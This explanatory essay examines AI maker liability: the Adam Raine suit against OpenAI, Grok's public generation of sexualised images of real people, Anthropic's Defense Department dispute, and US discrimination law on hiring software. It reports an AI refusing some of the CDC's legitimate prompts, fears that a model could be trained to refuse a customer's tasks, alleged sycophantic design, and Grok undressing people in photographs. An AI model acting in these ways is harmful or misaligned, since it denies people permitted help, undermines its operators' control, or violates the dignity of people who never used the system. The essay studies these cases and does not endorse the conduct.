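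OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its reply of November 2025, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It added that, to the extent that anyone could identify a cause, this might include his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

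OpenAI's list combines several different excuses. Forbidding a use makes it unauthorised but doesn't make it unforeseeable, because the rule is evidence that the company had thought of it. The difference matters in California, where, under the standard jury instruction, misuse excuses a maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was the sole cause of the harm. If the family is right about the 200 flags, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that these conversations were unforeseeable.

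Hart and Honoré's reason for stopping at the user is also weak here, because they had in mind someone who acts freely, deliberately and with full information, and a 16-year-old boy in despair hardly fits that description. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, because someone who was already at risk might have died without using a chatbot. The counts that each side cites are weak evidence. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but a message that urges someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide. And 100 such messages may do little good if the rest of the conversation encourages despair.

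After the family sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and that alert them if a child may be in distress. That suggests the company could have introduced the controls earlier, but not that they would have saved Adam.

Whether a chatbot is a product is also an open question, and it matters because the strict rules on defective design apply to products and not to services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In a similar case against Character Technologies, a court treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned particular design features. In February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated. Some plaintiffs blame a "sycophantic design", which resembles the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update.

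The pressure on the company has grown since then. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes bereaved families who, as of 1 December 2026, were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

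### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social media platform X, where people can address it in public posts. Around the new year of 2026, many users asked it to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and it posted the results, harming people who had not used the system themselves.

The research group AI Forensics studied a sample based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Another AI model classified 81% of these people as women and 2% as 18 or younger. The sample shows that making such images was a common use of Grok during that week. It doesn't show how many Grok made altogether or how many were illegal, since minimal attire includes swimwear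 and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves.

X put the responsibility on its users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it warned of consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content". X also said it removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*.

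The users who typed these requests did wrong, and many of them presumably knew it. But when someone uploads an illegal picture they have already made or found, X merely displays it. With Grok, the user supplied a photograph and a sentence, and the company's own system made the new picture and published it. The company therefore shares the blame with these users, as an artist would with his customers if he drew such pictures for anyone who asked.

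X soon removed the media tab from Grok's account and restricted image generation through the account to paying subscribers. The restriction may have reduced the number of images, but it also meant that anyone who still made one through the account was paying X. In mid-January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists the duties in question. Platforms must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and update that assessment before significantly changing their service. They must also take appropriate steps to keep the worst illegal content away from users, and remove illegal content quickly when they learn of it. These duties apply whether or not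 X wanted anyone to make the deepfakes. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block its site.

Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom says it judges whether platforms have taken appropriate steps and does not tell them which posts to remove. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation.

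In January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Digital Omnibus then added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. These bans target a particular harm, so the EU does not have to rely only on the purposes that providers declare.

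### Anthropic and the Defense Department

OpenAI and X were both accused of doing too little about misuse. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department began because the company wanted to rule out two uses in advance.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for the defence department allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, among other things, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two prohibitions.

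Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

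Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" in a meeting with the company, but he would not let a supplier veto military operations. The department already has to obey the law, and he thought elected leaders should decide what to do within it. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Michael thought this would give a private firm a role in operational decisions, and he feared that the company might disable or alter its model during a war.

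When Anthropic still refused in February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found no reasonable basis for the fear of sabotage. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The company's limits on military use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

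On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

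Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not a supply chain risk in the legal sense, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts' findings about control are compatible. Anthropic influences a model's behavior through training but loses that influence once the model is running on the department's systems. The department can test a new model before using it, which makes a hidden restriction less likely, though no test can reveal every refusal.

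On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their defence work.

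### What the companies knew, could prevent and had forbidden

| Company | What it knew | What it could prevent | What it had forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its monitoring had flagged Adam's messages, according to his family | It could change how ChatGPT answered, and later added parental controls | Adam's use broke its terms, according to OpenAI |
| X and xAI | People made their requests in public posts on X | They could make Grok refuse, and later announced that it would | Illegal content |
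| Anthropic | The department wanted to keep both uses open | It could refuse to supply the model or train it differently, but could not intervene after delivery | Both uses, in its contract terms |

All three companies had prohibited some uses, so a prohibition alone is not enough to settle who is responsible. It counts for more when the company has no better way to prevent the harm. Anthropic could not watch what the department did with Claude, so a contract was the main protection it could offer short of withholding the model or changing its training. X could see the requests and control the system that answered them, so it had better ways to prevent the harm than a rule against illegal content.

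X also had the simpler remedy. Very few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, so refusing such requests would hardly affect legitimate users, and each refusal may protect somebody. Under Hand's test, the case for a safeguard is therefore very strong. OpenAI's decision was harder, because talking may also help people in distress, and a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide could leave someone with nobody to talk to. The family's case is strongest when it concerns this particular user, whom the company's systems had, according to the family, already flagged many times.

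In Anthropic's case, nobody has shown that the department used Claude for either forbidden purpose. But if the company had given in and an autonomous weapon running on Claude had then killed a family by mistake, Anthropic could hardly have said that the customer alone was responsible. It had predicted such errors in writing, could have avoided contributing to them by refusing, and had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anyone who would hold Anthropic responsible for those deaths has to accept that it may refuse beforehand.

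This argument supports a company's right to decline business but not to run a customer's operations. It also depends on the company having a choice. Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. If he had, most of the responsibility for the results would have passed to the government.

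### Whether responsible makers must police their users

If makers have to answer for what people do with their systems, they will try to block anything that might go wrong, and lawful users will be refused help as a result. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A student with the same question about a disease might not have been able to get that help.

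Makers may also start to watch their users. To notice that a teenager is in danger, a company has to analyse what he writes, and an alert may tell his parents things he had good reason to keep from them. A company that forbids lawful uses is also exercising a power nobody elected it to hold. Thayer (2026) makes a military version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it, even if the supplier would never sabotage anything.

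A maker owes people reasonable precautions, but it does not have to guarantee that nobody will misuse its product. When it decides whether to add a filter, it should weigh the useful answers the filter would block as well as its price. A maker that blocks a thousand useful answers to prevent one minor harm has not acted responsibly.

Many precautions don't involve monitoring anyone. A company can build an image editor that will not undress people without knowing who is using it or why. Monitoring is harder to justify, and a company that promises its customers privacy should bear less responsibility for individual misuse that it has agreed not to see. This argument gives OpenAI little defence against the Raines, however. If their account is correct, OpenAI was already analysing Adam's messages, so he had lost that privacy and the company still had to decide what to do with the warnings.

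The complaint about unelected power is strongest when a legislature has considered a use and permitted it, because a company that then forbids the use substitutes its own judgment for the public's. But many uses of AI are lawful only because no legislature has considered them yet. Even where the law is settled, permission to do something doesn't oblige everyone to help. Doctors may refuse to take part in lawful executions, and few people think they are overriding the courts by doing so.

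We would judge doctors' refusals differently if the country had only one doctor. Similarly, a monopoly's restriction comes close to a law because customers cannot go elsewhere. But Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. Thayer's worry about uncertainty is then mainly a reason for suppliers to state their limits before anyone signs, and for customers to test a system before relying on it. Revealing a new limit in the middle of a battle would be far more dangerous than writing it into the contract.

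## Whether the law should test for intent or for effect

A supplier can write its limits into a contract, but a job applicant has no contract with the firm whose software ranks her. If the software rejects her unfairly, she has to rely on the law, and what she needs to prove depends on where she lives. Texas's AI act requires intent to discriminate, while in Illinois a discriminatory effect is enough. Colorado's legislators chose a third kind of rule in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect.

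### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. An employer who throws away every application with a foreign-sounding name is doing this. The claimant has to prove that the employer acted because of the characteristic, but not that the employer hated anyone. Disparate impact is a rule's unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

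The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power had employed Black workers at its North Carolina power station only as labourers, the worst-paid job. On the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high-school diploma, from anyone it hired for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. But the requirements were the same for everybody, the company helped to pay for workers to finish school, and the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

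The Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not only with the motives behind them. An employer could defend a requirement as a business necessity only if it was related to doing the job. Duke Power could not show this, because white workers hired earlier without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

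Congress wrote this test into the employment statute in 1991. A claim now has up to three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact. If she cannot separate the parts of a decision process, she may challenge the whole process.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

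The second sentence of the first step matters for AI, because often nobody can say which part of a trained model caused a rejection.

The US Constitution, which binds governments but not private firms, offers less protection. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that preferred veterans for public jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that the legislators had acted in spite of the effect on women, not because of it. This is nearly the same distinction as in the doctrine of double effect. A public employer that adopted Birch's ten-kilometre rule would pass this test if its reasons were Birch's, but fail if they were Alder's.

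### The four-fifths rule

Almost any rule affects some groups more than others, so somebody has to decide how large a difference matters. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb. If an employer selected people from one group at less than four-fifths the rate for another, the agencies generally treated the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and a program picks 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. The ratio is

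(30 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

This figure is below 0.8, so a claimant would have evidence for the first step. The figure would have been 0.8 if the program had picked 40 people from the second group.

The ratio doesn't show how many people applied. If ten people from each group had applied and the program had picked five and three, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. With 10,000 in each group, a program that picked 5,000 from the first and 4,500 from the second would pass with a ratio of 0.9, even though chance could hardly explain the gap of 500 people. The 1978 guidelines allowed for both problems, and courts also look at statistical significance. The second problem, a real gap that passes the test, matters more for AI because one vendor's program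 may screen applicants for thousands of employers.

### Texas and Illinois choose opposite tests

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent, although it can support other evidence. Texas would probably lose a case against Alder if it had only the rejection figures, but it could use them together with the designers' emails if they had discussed their real aim there.

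Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected applicant can complain but cannot sue under it. The attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, its data and the measures its makers use to evaluate it. The firm then has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the firm could have corrected to $200,000 for one it could not, with daily fines if the violation continues.

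Texas legislators had considered an effects test in an earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which defined algorithmic discrimination to include an unlawful "differential treatment or impact". In March 2025 Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed a bill that required intent instead, which the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Texas Two Step* (2025) describes as a "soft-touch" approach. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, a committee summary of that bill, still reported concerns that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, which an intent test does not address. But the final act does not change federal law, so an employer in Texas can still face a federal claim of disparate impact.

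An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect the same month. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of subjecting workers to discrimination in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. The zip code rule restricts the process as well as the effects, since an employer could break it before rejecting anyone. Read literally, it might not cover Alder's rule, which measures distance, but the effects test would cover both Alder's rule and Birch's. The amendment does not mention business necessity, which leaves some doubt about how employers such as Birch's customers could defend themselves.

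### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, adds that they had to assess their systems' impact and that penalties could reach $20,000 per violation.

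Governor Jared Polis signed the act but objected that it would regulate results regardless of intent, whereas discrimination law usually concerns intentional conduct. Disparate impact had been part of federal law for over fifty years, so the departure was smaller than he suggested. The act also considered a firm's care as well as its system's effects. A firm that had taken reasonable care would have complied even if its system went on to discriminate, just as a careful driver may hit someone without being negligent.

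Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it, which in effect postponed it again. According to xAI's complaint (2026), Governor Polis and the attorney general had asked for a delay until January 2027 so that people could work out a better law. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives people information and a chance to object, but contains no general duty to prevent discrimination. A deployer that uses a program to influence an important decision must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the program played and how to find out where the data came from. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have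 the authority to change the decision, must look at the relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to the program.

Deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". On 19 November, the state's department of law adopted rules for judging what is reasonable, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost of a review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must justify its refusal with specific evidence. The rules also make it harder for employers to avoid the law by leaving the final decision to a manager. If a program ranks applicants and the manager mostly interviews those at the top, the ranking may count as a material influence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring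 Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

For discrimination itself, the new law relies on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to what each did wrong. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. It would not be liable under this provision for any other use, even a misuse it foresaw, although it must tell deployers about harmful uses it knows of. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

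| Rule | What a claimant has to show | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employment law | Intent, or an unequal effect that the employer cannot justify | Workers, applicants and the government |
| Texas, 2026 | Intent to discriminate unlawfully | The attorney general |
| Illinois, 2026 | A discriminatory effect | Workers, through the state's human rights process |
| Colorado, 2024 (never took effect) | Lack of reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | The attorney general |
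| Colorado, 2027 | A failure to give notice, information or review; for discrimination, whatever existing state law requires | The attorney general for the new duties; existing claimants for discrimination |

### The federal government and *xAI v. Weiser*

Federal policy has moved towards an intent test. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told federal agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state effects tests. A president cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 law. But they can expect less help from the government, and most applicants rejected by software cannot afford to investigate it themselves.

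xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, claiming that the state's 2024 act was unconstitutional. It argued among other things that the act would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or to make up for past discrimination.

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department claimed that deployers who fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

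No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement that stops Weiser from enforcing the act or any replacement passed in the same session. The agreement covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to make that request after final adoption of the state's rules. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) noted on 27 November that the rules still needed an opinion from the attorney general and would become final 20 days after publication, and that xAI might not go ahead.

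The new law may therefore take effect on 1 January without anyone to enforce its duties of notice and review. But the order binds only the attorney general, so it does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under Colorado's older discrimination laws. The challenge is also weaker now, because the 2026 law has neither the duty of care nor the exemption for diversity that xAI and the Justice Department attacked, and a company can tell someone why a program rejected her without adjusting anyone's score.

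### The case for testing intent

Suppose a third firm, Cedar, trains a hiring program on records of which employees stayed longest. The program learns to prefer people with short commutes and shuts out most of the minority, just as Birch's does. Nobody at Cedar wanted or noticed this. The minority lives far from the workplace because of decades of housing policy that Cedar had no part in. Discrimination is a serious accusation, and defenders of an intent test think a firm should face it only if it has done something blameworthy.

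The effects test is less harsh than this suggests. Cedar's customers can defend the program by showing that it picks people who stay and that long service matters in the job. If they can't, they have been rejecting people for no good reason. The federal employment statute also limits the remedies. A court can order an employer that discriminated unintentionally to change its practice and pay lost wages, but further compensation and punitive damages require intent. Once the customers have seen the figures, they can fairly be held responsible for continuing to use the program. The objection about fault still has some force for the months before that, when they may owe wages because of a pattern nobody had seen.

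The Justice Department's point about calibration is more troubling. In the four-fifths example, an employer with 80 jobs to fill could avoid suspicion by hiring 44 people from the first group and 36 from the second, a ratio of 0.82. Six people from the first group would then lose jobs because of their group, so the employer would be committing disparate treatment to avoid a claim of disparate impact.

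In New Haven, Connecticut, white firefighters passed two promotion exams at nearly twice the rate of Black firefighters. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had itself discriminated by race, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

Since 1991, federal law has barred the crude form of calibration, in which employers adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race. An employer that fails the effects test is supposed to find a better criterion. The researchers who studied the health algorithm found one without using race.

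A harder case is a firm with two programs that predict equally well who will stay. One selects 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, while the second selects 44 and 36. The firm chooses the second because its results are more equal. It judges every applicant by the same criterion, though it chose that criterion with the groups in mind. Someone who thinks the law should ignore race completely will object here too. But the third step of the federal test calls for just this kind of choice, so the objection applies to federal disparate-impact law as well as Colorado's law. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in the New Haven case that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

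The objection seems much weaker here than against separate cut-offs. The people who would have got jobs under the first program had no right to that program, and the second one treats their applications the same way as everyone else's. New Haven's firefighters, by contrast, had studied for a particular exam and taken it before the city changed its mind.

The Justice Department also argues that laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results". That would be a good objection if a firm had to alter accurate predictions to make groups look equal. But a model can accurately predict the wrong thing, as the health algorithm did, and choosing a better target makes its results more useful.

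### The case for testing effects

Cedar is also the best example in favor of testing for effect. Its program rejects the same people as Alder's, and under an intent test those people could do nothing about it. When Congress banned job discrimination in 1964, someone usually had to decide to exclude people. A program trained on past decisions can pick up an old prejudice, or a pattern like the one in commuting times, after everyone responsible for it has retired. If the law tests only for intent, claimants will have less evidence to find as employers leave more of the decision to such programs.

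Intent is hard to prove even when it exists. A rejected applicant would need emails in which the designers reveal their motive, and designers who know the law will not write them. The company also holds the evidence for an effects claim, but that evidence consists of records of who applied and who got through, and it would be difficult to run a hiring system without keeping them.

An intent test may also discourage firms from checking their systems. If Cedar measures its program's results by race and does nothing about them, it creates evidence that it knew. Texas has partly dealt with this by protecting firms that discover a violation through testing. An effects test creates a similar problem, since a firm's own audit can help a claimant with the first step. But a firm has a stronger reason to audit under an effects test, because ignorance is no defence.

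Not every gap in the figures is unfair. A hospital that hires only qualified surgeons will exclude more people from groups with less access to medical school, but the requirement protects patients. The case for an effects test therefore depends on employers having a real chance to justify their rules. If courts rejected every justification, employers would have good reason to hire by quota.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

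Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used recruitment software from Workday, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

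In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his claim of disparate impact go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom the software had not recommended. That group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software had been involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the period. Neither ruling decided whether the software had disadvantaged older applicants.

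To win under an intent test, Mobley would have to show that someone at Workday or one of the employers wanted to keep out people like him. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a program made the decision without anyone reading his application, which makes it harder to find a person with a motive. Under Texas's act he could not bring the claim himself, and the attorney general would have the same difficulty proving intent.

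Under an effects test, he has to identify the practice that harmed him and show that it selects older applicants at a lower rate. If the software recommended half of the applicants under 40 and only 30% of the older ones, the ratio would be 0.6, as in the earlier example. He would still need to show that the gap was caused by the software and not by something else, for instance older people applying for jobs that were harder to get. The defence is also easier in age cases than in race cases, because an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that this part of the age law protects employees but not applicants, though their decisions do not bind a court in California.

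Colorado's new law would help Mobley before he decided whether to sue. If he applied for a job there next year and a program influenced his rejection, the employer would have to tell him so and, if he asked, name the program, its developer and the sources of its data. He could correct mistakes in his record and ask for a person to review the decision. But to win a discrimination claim, he would still have to meet the tests in the state's older laws.

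Workday's share of the liability would then depend on how it had marketed and set up its product. If it had sold the software as a way to reject applicants automatically, it could be liable along with the employer. But if it had sold the software only to advise recruiters, and an employer let it reject applicants without anyone reading their applications, the employer alone would probably be liable, even if Workday could have guessed that this would happen.
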